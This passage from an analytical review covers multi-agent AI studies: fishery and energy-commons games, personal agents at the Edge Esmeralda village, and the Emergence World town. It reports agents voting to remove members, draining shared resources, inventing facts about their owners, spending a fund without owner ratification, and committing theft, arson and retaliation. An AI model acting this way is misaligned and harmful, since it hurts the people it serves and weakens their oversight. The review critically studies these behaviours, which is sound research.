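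Rehm then tried three changes to the live game under fatal scarcity. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the intact rate from 2.5 to 15 percent, not a significant gain, even though every proposed law to remove members now passed. Letting the models reason at length raised it to 27.5 percent, but in all eleven of those intact runs the agents had removed members. Starting the treasury with 100 tons also produced eleven intact runs, and all five agents remained in ten of them. At the lake's lowest capacity the group is short by 7 tons a round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the treasury had enough for everyone. The agents still had to pass a law to share it out, and in most runs they failed to save the group.

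### Comparing overuse with a plan that works

A survival rate is hard to interpret without knowing how well any group could have done, so *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. Four AI agents play households that produce electricity by day but don't have enough left over for the night. Together they are 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short each round. They can request electricity from a shared reserve, cut their own demand or contribute daytime surplus. They cannot communicate, and their instructions are to keep their own supply going for as long as the run lasts.

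The reserve regrows like a fish stock:

regrowth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K its capacity and r the regrowth rate. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at r × K/4. With K at 60 kWh, the researchers set r so that this peak was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round. In the first two settings the reserve can replace everything the households lack, and in the last two it cannot.

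Groups running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 preserved the reserve almost perfectly in the first two settings and overused it in the last two. At the lowest regrowth rate, 29 of 30 runs drained it almost completely within 24 rounds. This depletion may have been unavoidable, because demand exceeded the fastest possible regrowth.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a single planner would do on behalf of all four households, under the same rules and with the same possible actions. The planner chose one fixed policy for how much to contribute, cut and request, and gave each later round 95 percent of the weight of the one before. In all four settings, this plan kept the reserve at or above its most productive level, so the agents' overuse was avoidable. The search covered only simple policies, so failing to find such a plan would not have proved that none existed.

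A second calculation assumed that each household looked after only itself. With the same weight on later rounds as in the first calculation, these selfish households also preserved the reserve. When each round counted 90 percent as much as the one before, they ran it down about as far as the AI groups did. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the result. The AI groups behaved like selfish, impatient users, although the researchers point out that poor planning or a weak grasp of regrowth could produce the same behavior.

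The lake on Rehm's self-sacrifice ballot is the opposite case, because its 364 tons cannot feed five agents who need 420 under any plan. Losing one agent there is not a failure of cooperation, but losing four would be. The live game needs a separate calculation, because its lake starts at 100 tons and a good planner could save some of the early surplus. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a scale that makes such cases comparable, where 0 is the worst welfare a group could reach in a given game and 1 is the best.

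### What human participants would change

GovSim, GovSim-SelfGovern and the energy commons had no human participants, and every run used models from a single developer. Piatti and colleagues designed their platform so that people could join and called this a promising next step.

People would probably respond less strongly than AI agents to some rules, so a law that works well among agents could have a much weaker effect on people. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compared people and AI agents in a public goods game. Making contributions visible raised people's contributions by about 6 percent of their endowment, while AI agents' contributions rose from about 35 percent of their endowment to about 60 percent.

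Lawmaking would also change. Most people cannot read Python, so they would depend on the summary and the list of effects. Agents would have an advantage in drafting. Exile would cost a person real money if the experimenters paid participants for their catch. A group short of fish would have to decide whether a person or an agent should leave.

To test what difference people make, experimenters could run all-human, all-agent and mixed groups on the same lake, each with and without lawmaking, and assign participants at random. They would then compare how much lawmaking improves survival in the mixed groups with how much it does in the other two. This would be expensive, because forty runs per condition were too few to confirm a 22.5-point gain among agents, and even forty all-human groups of five would require 200 people.

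The self-sacrifice ballot would be an easier place to start. Experimenters could show people and agents the same lake and the same law, and vary only whether the member it removes is a person or an agent. The votes would show whether people give up agents more readily than one another, and whether agents give up people more readily than other agents. Testing the agents needs no human players, because a prompt can describe a member as human, as the prompts in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) did. As that study's title suggests, a group of agents can cooperate about as much as a group of people while its members behave quite differently, which is a reason to compare individual votes as well as group results.

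## A month-long village with personal AI agents

Edge Esmeralda is a temporary village that brings several hundred people to Healdsburg, in northern California, for up to four weeks of talks, workshops and shared meals. At the 2026 edition, from 30 May to 27 June, anyone who stayed for more than a day could have a personal AI agent. Each agent worked for someone who lived in the village and felt the results, unlike the agents in the simulated fisheries, which had no principals. Kosters, Law and Vendrov (2026) describe the experiment in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. They led it on behalf of Edge City, which organises the village, and Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and funds AI prototypes.

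### Who came and what their agents could do

Edge Esmeralda (2026) announced that it expected more than 500 people over the month, with about 150 on site at any one time. An Italian article written after the event, beppegrillo.it's *Edge Esmeralda* (2026), puts the total at 850 people from more than 60 countries.

To get an agent, a resident signed in with a one-time code, created a private bot on the messaging app Telegram and approved a pairing code. Each agent was a separate copy of the open-source program Hermes, with its own memory and scheduled tasks. Residents who already had an agent could connect it instead. At the first public workshop, dozens of people tried to sign up at once, and both the system and Kosters's demonstration on stage broke down.

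An agent could search the calendar and the village wiki, sign its user up for events, summarise the group chat and suggest people to meet. According to the onboarding talk, Edge Esmeralda's *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), it asked its user for confirmation before booking anything or sharing their profile with the village. At first, people used their agents mainly for practical questions, such as where dinner was. One early tester praised the set-up, then complained a few messages later that the agent had made up a summary of who they were.

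By the end there were 239 agents, and participants had sent them 4,866 recorded messages, or about 20 per agent. Kosters and his co-authors also count 17.5 billion tokens, the units of text a model processes, although beppegrillo.it reports just over six billion. On the higher count, the agents processed about 3.6 million tokens for every message from a person. An agent rereads its instructions and memory at each step, so even a short question can use many tokens. But much of the total probably came from work that nobody had requested at that moment, such as the daily briefings and the negotiations between agents.

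### How 82 AI personas spent $10,000

The village had a community fund of $10,000, plus $10,000 in matching money, and AI personas called Sims decided how to spend it. A Sim is a language-model agent that follows a short written brief on its owner's values, priorities and way of speaking. Simocracy, a tool from the technology organisation Protocol Labs, ran the process. Residents could create a Sim in a five-minute interview, according to Edge City's village guide, *What Can My Agent Do?*. A funding proposal on GainForest's website scheduled the launch event for 19 June, eight days before the village closed, so many owners probably had little time to learn how their Sim made decisions.

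Residents created 82 Sims and 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, the participating Sims evaluated the proposals independently and an optimiser distributed $1,000. For each proposal, a Sim explained its reasoning and drew a marginal-value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do once the proposal has received a given amount. Simocracy's slide presentation *Bhutan AI Residency* (2026) explains that the optimiser distributes the budget in small steps, each time to the proposal where the next dollar is worth most.

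In an invented example, Ana and Ben each have a Sim, and the two proposals are bicycle repairs and a film night. Let x be the number of dollars a proposal has already received. If the optimiser averages the Sims' curves, as this example assumes, a Sim that wrote larger numbers for everything would have more voting power.

| | Value of the next dollar for bicycle repairs | Value of the next dollar for the film night |
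|---|---|---|
| Ana's Sim | 12 − x/100 | 4 − x/100 |
| Ben's Sim | 8 − x/100 | 8 − x/100 |
| Average | 10 − x/100 | 6 − x/100 |

The first $400 goes to bicycle repairs, where the average value of another dollar falls from 10 to 6. Another dollar is now worth 6 in either place, so the optimiser splits the remaining $600 equally. Bicycle repairs end with $700 and the film night with $300. The next dollar would be worth 3 to either, so moving money between them could not raise the average value. Ana's Sim alone would have chosen $900 for repairs and $100 for the film night, and Ben's would have chosen $500 for each.

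Suppose Ben's Sim misread him, and he would have valued the first dollar for the film night at 4 instead of 8. With the correct curve, the split would have been $800 and $200, so the error moved $100. Among 82 Sims, one such mistake would hardly matter. But if many Sims misread their owners in the same direction, perhaps because they ran on the same model, the errors would not cancel out.

The real fund paid for 3D-printer filament, a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets, among other things. The organisers report that the residents whom the Sims represented did not confirm the final allocation before Simocracy recorded it. But Simocracy's slides say that a Sim reports back and its owner confirms, and beppegrillo.it reports that residents made the final decision. The organisers' account is more credible, since they had little reason to invent a shortcoming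 in their own experiment.

Their evidence on whether the Sims represented people well consists of comments from two owners. One said their Sim had voted much as they would have, and the other was fond of their Sim but corrected one of its votes. Kosters and colleagues conclude that any such system must include ratification by principals and ways to correct, withdraw from or appeal a decision.

Owners could ratify either their own Sim's curves, to check that it represents them, or the final split, to decide whether they accept the collective result. They might reject the split even if every curve was accurate. Kosters and his co-authors also worry that people who let an agent vote for them may read fewer proposals, hear fewer opposing arguments and revise fewer of their views, and neither kind of ratification addresses this. But some of the 82 owners might have ignored the fund if they had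 needed to read 35 proposals themselves. The report doesn't include a count of residents who would have taken part without a Sim, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

### From 9,688 possible introductions to 147

When the agents arranged introductions, people did have the final say. Index Network, the company that built this part of the system, collected 505 "intents", which were things participants told their agents they wanted. Some wanted a cofounder or a funder, and one wanted to sell a spare bottle of milk. From these intents and people's profiles, the software identified 9,688 possible connections.

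The agents then negotiated for their principals. An agent could explain why two people should meet, ask a question, demand evidence for a claim, suggest a better reason, or refuse. About twenty residents wrote their own instructions for these negotiations, although the organisers had not suggested it. The agents held 11,593 sessions, more than two for every message participants sent them, and 82 percent of these sessions ended within two exchanges.

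Only 572 opportunities, about 6 percent of the possible connections, reached the people concerned. They accepted roughly a quarter of these (147) and began to chat. Kosters and his co-authors do not report how many chats led to a meeting or a lasting collaboration, though one organiser did overhear someone open a conversation with "Hey, my Hermes said I should talk to you."

A connection went ahead only if both agents found a reason for it, so the low acceptance rate suggests that the agents' agreement was a poor guide to what their owners would do. Some people may have been too busy or overlooked the suggestion, and Index Network decided that Telegram was the wrong interface. Still, the village spent $10,000 without asking the owners first, although it asked both people before starting a chat.

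Time may be one reason. For accepted connections, the agents negotiated for a median of 4.9 seconds, while the median time from discovery until both people said yes was 20 hours. Waiting 20 hours for the owners in each of ten funding rounds would have taken more than eight days, about as long as the village had left after the planned launch of Simocracy. Owners could have confirmed all ten rounds together at the end, but then they would have had to reconsider $10,000 of linked decisions at once.

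### The model credits ran out

Every question, briefing and negotiation cost money, because the agents ran on commercial AI models. According to the onboarding talk, each agent would get $25 of credit, paid for by Cosmos Institute and the Foresight Institute, and probably more if people used their agents. During the month, the agents used up the shared credits. Kosters and his co-authors conclude that agents can each serve their own user well and still create a problem for the whole village.

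This was a commons failure with real users. Each agent's principal got the full benefit of another search or negotiation, while the sponsors paid for it and everyone else had less credit left. This could happen without selfish or malicious agents, because an agent that tries hard to be helpful has a reason to check one more source or approach one more person, and that aim alone doesn't give it a reason to leave credit for a stranger's agent.

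Credits do not regrow as fish do, so a village with a fixed budget can only spread it over the remaining days. A budget of $25 per agent for four weeks comes to about 90 cents a day. Participants were also told in the onboarding talk that they could run their agent on their own paid subscription, an option that fishers on a shared lake don't have. People who could afford this depended less on the shared supply.

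The organisers' choices may also explain much of the shortage. Edge City's guide describes an automatic morning brief, afternoon summary of connections and evening question. If these used a large share of the credits, the agents ran out partly because of their default settings. The budget may also have been too small. In its announcement, Edge Esmeralda had sought $60,000 to $90,000 for computing, or at least $120 for each of 500 expected attendees. That minimum is nearly five times the credit that agents started with.

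The report does not break down how much each agent spent and on what, which we would need to know to separate these explanations. A calculation like the one Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made for their simulated households would test whether the agents could have done the same useful work within the budget, for example by skipping briefings that nobody read.

### Too many people to meet

Attention was scarce too. Vendrov's notes from the first week describe overflowing schedules and too many promising conversations. After one talk, four or five people messaged him to ask for a meeting, and arranging these meetings also became a burden. Each had a good reason to write, but together they asked for more time than he had.

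Like road capacity in the commuters' game, attention recovers by the next day. Agents make it easier to overuse, because an agent can write a request in seconds while the recipient needs minutes to consider it. But an agent can also protect its principal's attention. Kosters's agent reminded him of a talk he had forgotten, and the negotiations filtered out about 94 percent of the possible introductions before anyone had to read them.

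There is little evidence that agents made the overload worse. If each of the 572 opportunities went to two people, that comes to about five suggestions per agent over the month. Some popular residents may have received far more, but five would not fill anyone's calendar. The village also had more than 800 events, according to beppegrillo.it, and the people who messaged Vendrov had just heard the same talk. Kosters and his co-authors write that residents already faced too many promising connections. Their warning that agents can generate activities faster than a community can absorb them is plausible, but the village did not test it.

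### What the organisers predicted and what they reported

Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda published five predictions and promised to pre-register its hypotheses. Pre-registration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data, so that researchers cannot decide afterwards which results count. The organisers also planned surveys at the start and end, a dataset and formal report by September 2026, and a paper by October. The report that Kosters and his co-authors published on 31 July is an essay about the month. It does not mention a pre-registration, present survey results or go through the predictions.

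| Prediction | Related evidence in the July report | What a test would also need |
|---|---|---|
| People with active agents make more new acquaintances than people with dormant ones | 147 accepted introductions | Acquaintances made by each group |
| Agents form local conventions within the first week | 469 posts on an agents' forum, including work on a constitution | When and where conventions appeared |
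| Agents bargain, and some adopt strategies their principals would reject | 11,593 negotiations; some agents invented personal details or ideas and attributed them to their principals | How often principals would have objected |
| People delegate logistics sooner than relationships | Practical questions were the main use at first | Types of task week by week |
| Agents broaden participation in decisions more than they deepen it | 82 Sims and 35 proposals | Participation without agents, and the quality of decisions |

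The prediction about logistics was the most accurate, though people also let agents negotiate introductions, which the organisers had expected them to delegate slowly or not at all. The prediction about bargaining matters most for safety. An agent that invents a fact about its principal may have made an error, so these cases do not show that agents pursued their own strategies. Edge Esmeralda had also said it would look for collusion and manipulation. The July report describes neither, but without a systematic search, this is weak evidence that they did not occur.

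There was no control group, because everyone staying more than a day could claim an agent. Comparing active users with the rest would not reliably show the agents' effect, since sociable or technically skilled people may use an agent more and would have met more people anyway. fazexpoint (2026), in *edge city recap*, recalls that a person at the front desk suggested people to meet, and that a chance encounter moments later led to a friendship that deepened over the next three weeks. Some of the 147 pairs might also have met without an agent. The sign-up system could not handle everyone at once anyway, so the organisers could have created a fair comparison by drawing lots for who received an agent in the first week and who waited until the second.

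The participants were also far from typical. fazexpoint paid $800 for a week, and the Cosmos Institute offered free tickets to people in its network in *Coasean bargaining in the real world* (2026). Kosters and his co-authors acknowledge that an unusually high proportion of participants were builders, some of whom wrote new tools for the agents during the event. Builders probably tolerate faulty agents better than most people do and know more about how to correct them.

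The people who ran the experiment also wrote the July report, and many of their figures come from the companies whose products it tested. They are open about failures, including the exhausted credits and the missing ratification, which makes the report more trustworthy as a description of what happened. It is much weaker evidence that the agents improved village life. Simocracy's makers, in their session description for DWeb Camp (2026), called the tool a small experiment that they had tried at two informal events.

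### The comparison they propose next

The Cosmos Institute report proposes comparing the same kinds of activity in the next village under three conditions: led by people, led by agents with human ratification, and mixed. It does not define the mixed condition. For the community fund, residents could distribute the money themselves in some rounds, approve or reject their Sims' decisions in others, and evaluate proposals alongside the Sims in the rest.

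In 2026 the Sims' decisions took effect without ratification, and none of these conditions repeats that. The organisers could still learn what ratification changes by recording each allocation before the owners see it and counting how often the owners alter it. Few alterations would not prove that the Sims were accurate, because busy owners may approve whatever they are shown. It would help to ask some owners for their own valuations before showing them the Sim's curves.

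A harder problem is that ten rounds divided among three conditions would leave only three or four rounds for each. The organisers cannot treat the 82 owners as 82 independent tests, because residents of one village talk to one another. The rounds are not independent either, since funding a sauna in one round affects what people want in the next. The organisers could run several separate funds at the same time, each with its own residents and proposals, and assign the conditions to the funds at random.

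## A simulated town governed by AI agents

Emergence World is a simulated town built by the New York company Emergence AI. No people live there, and its agents have no owners, whereas every agent at Edge Esmeralda had an owner nearby who could correct it. The agents run for days or weeks without supervision, make their own laws and need energy to stay alive. The paper *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the town and a study that ran it with five different populations. Its most widely reported claim is that well-behaved agents can pick up bad behaviour from their neighbours.

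### Life in the town

Ten agents share more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The town's clock and weather follow New York's, and the agents can read current news and search the web. Akkil and colleagues say this makes the town more than a sandbox. In the terms of Tomašev and colleagues, it is still a sandbox, but one permeable to information.

Each agent has a profession and a personality, and it keeps a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. It can act only through tools, which are commands that the software carries out. Of the more than 120 tools, about 30 are always available, such as walking somewhere or sending a message. Many others work only in particular places, so an agent has to go to the library to do research and to the town hall to vote.

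An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more in a regular contest where agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, which can leave the victim unable to recharge.

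Any agent can propose a change to the town. A proposal passes when 70 percent of all agents support it. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so in a full town a proposal needs six more votes. An AI administrator that the residents cannot see then carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, redistribute credits, add a tool, or create or delete an agent, and most of these changes cannot be undone.

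In Rehm's fishery, each law ran as code, but here an AI model has to carry out each decision and can fail to do so. In one of the five worlds, the administrator marked a proposal to create a new agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival, and two of them published a welcome letter.

### What the prompt forbids and what the software blocks

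The software makes some acts impossible, such as punching someone across town. But agents have working tools for theft, violence and arson, which Akkil and colleagues included to create moral dilemmas. The software doesn't block these acts, although the prompt describes violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act. Witnesses to a theft know who did it, victims can file a complaint, and the agents can vote for sanctions.

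But the instructions also encourage crime. Each agent has a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, just before the sentence that calls violence criminal. The arson description tells an agent to set fires only if its character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads more like guidance for playing a character than a ban. The conflict mediator is told to create productive conflict by means that include physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist is told to take what it can. An agent that punches a neighbour may therefore be violating the ban on violence because it followed another instruction.

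The agents in all five worlds had the same roles and rules, so differences between the worlds are easier to interpret than the amount of crime in any one of them. However, the prompts were not quite identical because each one named the model that the agent ran on, and a model could in principle have adjusted its behavior to fit its reputation.

### Five worlds over fifteen days

In four of the worlds, all ten agents ran on the same model. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Akkil and colleagues call this the mixed world, though it contained no people.

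The table combines their results with crime totals from Emergence AI's blog post *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The proposal counts for the Grok and multi-vendor worlds come from IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*. A crime is a punch, a theft or an act of arson that succeeded.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
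| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% of votes in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% approved | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | No votes cast | 0 |
| Multi-vendor | 3 | 237 or 352 | 59 proposals, 37% rejected | 15 |

For the multi-vendor world, the paper's count by agent adds up to 237 crimes, while the blog post gives 352. The paper also gives two figures for Flora, the agent that set the most fires: 28 in the count by agent and 56 in the account of her campaign. Neither text explains these differences. They don't change the order of the five worlds, but they make the exact figures for this one uncertain.

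Crime alone cannot explain why the Grok town died out, although IBTimes UK blames lawbreaking for its breakdown. Its agents committed about 46 crimes a day, as did the agents in the Gemini town, all ten of whom survived. Agents die when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, so it is more useful to ask why Grok's agents failed to keep themselves charged. Theft may have been part of the reason. Theft is very unlikely to explain the deaths in the GPT-5-mini town, where the agents committed two crimes in total and died because they neglected the actions they needed to survive.

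That town also shows why a low crime count can mislead. Akkil and colleagues put its violation rate at 0.4 percent of all actions. If this rate refers to the same two crimes, the ten agents took only about 500 actions in total before they died, so the low count reflects their inactivity more than their obedience to the law.

The worlds differed visibly within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues think operators could learn to predict from early data how a population will turn out. That may be possible, but these five runs can't establish it, because the researchers assigned the outcome labels after seeing the results and the Grok town was already extinct by the fifth day. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to choose a prediction rule using some runs and then apply it to the first days of new ones.

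### A town that almost never voted no

The agents in the Claude world passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable. They kept passing measures until the end of the run, but more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported 332 votes in favour of 58 proposals, but 332 is the total number of votes cast, of which about 325 were in favour.

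Akkil and colleagues regard 55 to 85 percent of votes in favour as healthy. They read a lower share as gridlock and a higher one as rubber-stamping. They chose these limits themselves, but the concern behind them is reasonable. Voting protects a town only if bad proposals can fail, and 98 percent approval could mean either that all the proposals were good or that the voters would have accepted anything.

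The voting procedure hides some dissent, but too little to explain the result. A vote closes as soon as six agents have joined the proposer, so any agent that would have voted no after that is not recorded. Suppose that one agent opposed every proposal, the other eight voters supported it, and all nine voted in random order. The opponent would vote before the sixth yes two times out of three, and about 10 percent of the recorded votes would be against. The actual figure was 2 percent. Either hardly any agent opposed proposals regularly, or opponents stayed away from the town hall. Staying away counts against a proposal as much as voting no, because the threshold is 70 percent of all agents, not of those who vote.

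The prompt told the agents to weigh each proposal critically and not just vote for everything. They may have agreed anyway because they all ran on the same model. An argument that convinces one copy of Claude will probably convince the next, so ten such votes reflect much less independent judgement than the votes of ten different people. But a shared model does not always produce agreement, since the Gemini agents voted against one another much more often.

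The agents' agreement may also have a favourable explanation. The administrator checks proposals for clarity before the vote, and the agents may have settled their differences in conversation. All ten survived the 15 days without a recorded crime, so their agreement did no obvious damage in that time. Akkil and colleagues take the large number of votes as a sign of real engagement, while the company's blog post describes a rubber stamp.

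An experimenter could decide between these readings by submitting a few harmful or self-contradictory proposals and counting how many pass. AI agents can vote against proposals, and in Rehm's fishery they rejected nearly every law whose ballot showed that it would remove a member.

The 32 new articles are also a poor sign of the town's health, because counting them does not show whether anyone obeyed them. Akkil and colleagues make this point and add that a high count may mean too much regulation.

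### Did the neighbours corrupt Claude?

Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's agents broke the rules in the worlds where all ten agents ran on the same model and in the multi-vendor world, where they lived among agents that behaved differently. They call the change normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

| Model | Agents in the multi-vendor world | Violations there | Share of their actions there | Share in the single-model world |
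|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | 3 | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | 2 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

The Claude results attracted the most attention. In its blog post, Emergence AI wrote that Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" and suggested that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, reported that Claude-powered agents began committing theft, coercion and other misconduct.

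These descriptions refer to three acts by one agent, Kade, on day 10. Kade, a risk researcher running on Claude, had broken no rules for the first nine days. By then Flora, who ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade threatened Flora, beginning "You burned my home twice", and then stole credits from her twice. Kade broke no rules after that, and Lovely, the other Claude-based agent, never broke any.

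This looks like retaliation. If Kade had absorbed the habits of a violent town, we would expect repeated offences or attacks on agents that had done nothing to it. Kade's threat was also an accusation, which suggests Kade still regarded arson as wrong. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, people paid to punish free-riders without becoming free-riders themselves. Kade's thefts had a similar target, though unlike those punishments they were crimes under the town's rules.

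*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) ties social norms to shared expectations, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that a norm has changed. To show normative drift, researchers would need to find out what Kade expected its neighbours to do, and what it thought they would approve of, before and after the fires.

The comparison with the Claude world does not show whether Kade was following a learned norm or retaliating, because nobody burned down Kade's home there. Claude-based agents may be equally willing to retaliate in both worlds but have had a reason to do so only in the multi-vendor one. The platform lets experimenters stage attacks, so they could have a scripted arsonist burn Kade's home in the Claude world. If Kade retaliated there too, provocation would be enough to explain the behavior. They could also remove Flora from the multi-vendor world after the fires and see whether the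 behavior continues, as it should if it is a learned norm, or stops, as retaliation should.

Other evidence counts against corruption. On day 12 Lovely published a statistical analysis of the town's behaviour, which cited earlier work by Kade and included four predictions to be checked later. Lovely also built a monument to the agents that had died. A separate audit of deception confirmed no lies by either Claude-based agent in this world, though it confirmed several in the all-Claude world.

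Grok's agents changed far more. Their violation rate fell by about nine tenths, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the restraining influence of a peaceful majority. Elsewhere they call the same population a "high-violation majority" when they praise the Claude-based pair for working in spite of it. The majority was peaceful by number of agents, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations and the other eight agents committed 21.

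Peaceful neighbours may well have restrained the Grok-based agents, but not necessarily by changing their norms. An agent whose neighbours don't hit back gets into fewer fights, even if its idea of acceptable conduct stays the same. On the first evening in the all-Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back at once, and within 90 minutes the fighting had spread to threats and theft. In the multi-vendor world, Anchor ran on Gemini instead.

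The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role. The 4.6 percent rate covers all ten roles in the all-Grok town, including the conflict mediator and the resource strategist. In the multi-vendor world, Grok ran only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The two rates also cover different periods, because the all-Grok town lasted only about four days. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles over the same first days in both worlds.

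Roles do not explain everything either. Anchor's instructions called for conflict more openly than any other agent's, yet when run on Gemini it committed only three violations, while Flora and Mira, on the same model, committed 114 and 102. This makes an average for Gemini hard to interpret, since it depends mostly on two agents. Flora and Mira also kept attacking while living among eight mostly peaceful agents for much of the run, which fits poorly with the idea that agents have a strong tendency to copy the majority.

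In the multi-vendor world, the total number of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. According to the company's blog post, seven of the ten agents had died, which is a simpler explanation for the levelling off than the one Akkil and colleagues give. They treat the curve as the main evidence for normative drift and suggest that the population may have developed some restraint.

A model's behavior among copies of itself can be a poor guide to its behavior among different agents. The Grok figures are a striking example, though their cause is unclear. This supports the researchers' proposal to test models in realistic mixtures before certifying them as safe, but it does not show that being around badly behaved agents changes a model's values.

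### One run, cheaper models and no people

Akkil and colleagues ran each of the five configurations several times but report only one run of each, which they chose as representative. They say that each world had the same general character in every run, though the numbers varied. Without the other runs, readers cannot tell whether Kade's retaliation was typical or happened once, or how much Grok's violation rate changes from run to run. The researchers describe their observations as illustrations, not causal claims about the models, but most press reports left out this caution.

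They also used cheaper models. Three were the "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions of their families, but the fourth, Claude Sonnet, is not Anthropic's smallest model. Grok ran without extended reasoning. In Rehm's fishery, letting the models reason at length changed how many groups survived intact, so the Grok town's collapse may not be a guide even to how the same company's reasoning models would behave.

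The company that built the platform also ran the study, and it concludes in its blog post that formally verified safety architectures must become a foundation of future AI systems. Software in such a system would check mathematically stated conditions before letting an agent act. None of the five worlds tested this approach, though there are good arguments for it. A sixth world with the same agents and no working arson tool would at least have shown whether the agents turned to other forms of harm.

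No people lived in the town, so the study cannot show how human residents would respond to an arsonist agent, or whether agents would treat people as they treated each other. Harm to people would also be more serious. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* raises the question of whether agents would behave this way in the real world. That depends partly on the prompt, since few employers would tell an agent that it can restore its influence by punching another agent.

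No independent team appears to have published a replication since June 2026. The project's GitHub page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, announced a second season with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and a reasoning version of Grok, but no results seem to have followed. Press coverage still continued, and as late as November *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) presented an experiment in which some models built stable homes and others burned everything down.

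Outsiders could check much of the argument about drift without rerunning the simulation. The paper promises logs of the reported runs, but in June the GitHub page still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon". They could use that record to count Flora's fires, compare the three Grok roles over the same days and see how often agents on each model struck first.

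## Courts and dispute resolution in a sandbox

After Flora burned down Kade's home in Emergence World, Kade could have filed a complaint, but the residents would have had to vote on any sanction. A court gives that decision to an adjudicator, meaning the person, panel or AI model that settles disputes under the sandbox's rules. Some researchers have studied AI adjudicators in simulated societies without people, and others have given the same cases to AI models and people.

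### How simulated people decide to steal

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a society in which AI agents decide whether to break the law. For the large simulation, software draws 10,000 character profiles from national statistics. Each profile gives a person's age, gender, education, job status, income, drug use and contact with gangs. The software links these attributes so that, for example, income depends on education and gender.

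A language model then reads one profile and one scene. In the theft scene, the character craves luxury and sees a Hermès bag it can't afford in a shop window. The model picks a single letter to choose whether the character borrows money, steals the bag or walks away. The share of characters that steal is the simulated crime rate. In another scene, a stranger in a bar shoves the character, who can hit him with a bottle.

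The researchers compared these shares with recorded crimes per inhabitant in four unnamed countries. The table shows one developed country (A) and one developing country (D), with results from two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3-70B.

| | Recorded | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, country A | 1.35% | 1.16% | 1.03% |
| Assault, country A | 0.26% | 0.25% | 11.99% |
| Theft, country D | 0.04% | 0.28% | 2.41% |
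| Assault, country D | 0.03% | 2.17% | 41.00% |

Qwen also came within about 0.2 percentage points in the other two countries, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulation largely reproduces real crime rates. But a recorded rate depends on how many temptations people meet and how many crimes the police hear about, while the simulated rate is the share of characters that give in to one temptation. A cheaper bag or an unguarded door in the scenario could change the simulated rate without changing the recorded one.

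Wang and colleagues attribute the high simulated crime rates in developing countries to crimes that go unreported there. That may be part of the reason, but if matches count as evidence for the simulation and mismatches are blamed on the statistics, the comparison can hardly show that the simulation is wrong. Unreported crime also cannot explain why Llama's assault rate in country A is 48 times Qwen's.

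The total can also be right for the wrong reasons. In country A, 4.39 percent of the characters that used drugs stole the bag, and none of the others did. A researcher who used this simulation to test a drug treatment programme might conclude that the programme would eliminate theft.

The agents responded to punishment in the expected direction. Many more stole when the prompt stated that stealing had no legal consequences. When it specified a penalty of one to two years in prison, no agent in country A committed any simulated crimes. Real thieves steal despite such penalties, often because they expect not to be caught, so the simulation is a poor guide to how much a given penalty would deter people.

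### A company, three workers and a changing law

The smaller simulation in *Law in Silico* has a working legal system. A company and three workers live in an isolated town and each act twice a month for four months. The company wants profit. A worker's welfare score rises with cash, hourly wage and the company's spending on safety, and falls with hours worked.

The agents can do anything they can describe in words, and a language model called the Game Master decides what happens. When someone sues, a judicial module checks whether the act broke an existing law, because it can punish only illegal acts. If it did, an enforcement module sets the penalty. At fixed intervals, a legislative module reviews the lawsuits, especially those that no law covered, and can add, change or repeal laws. Language models run all these modules.

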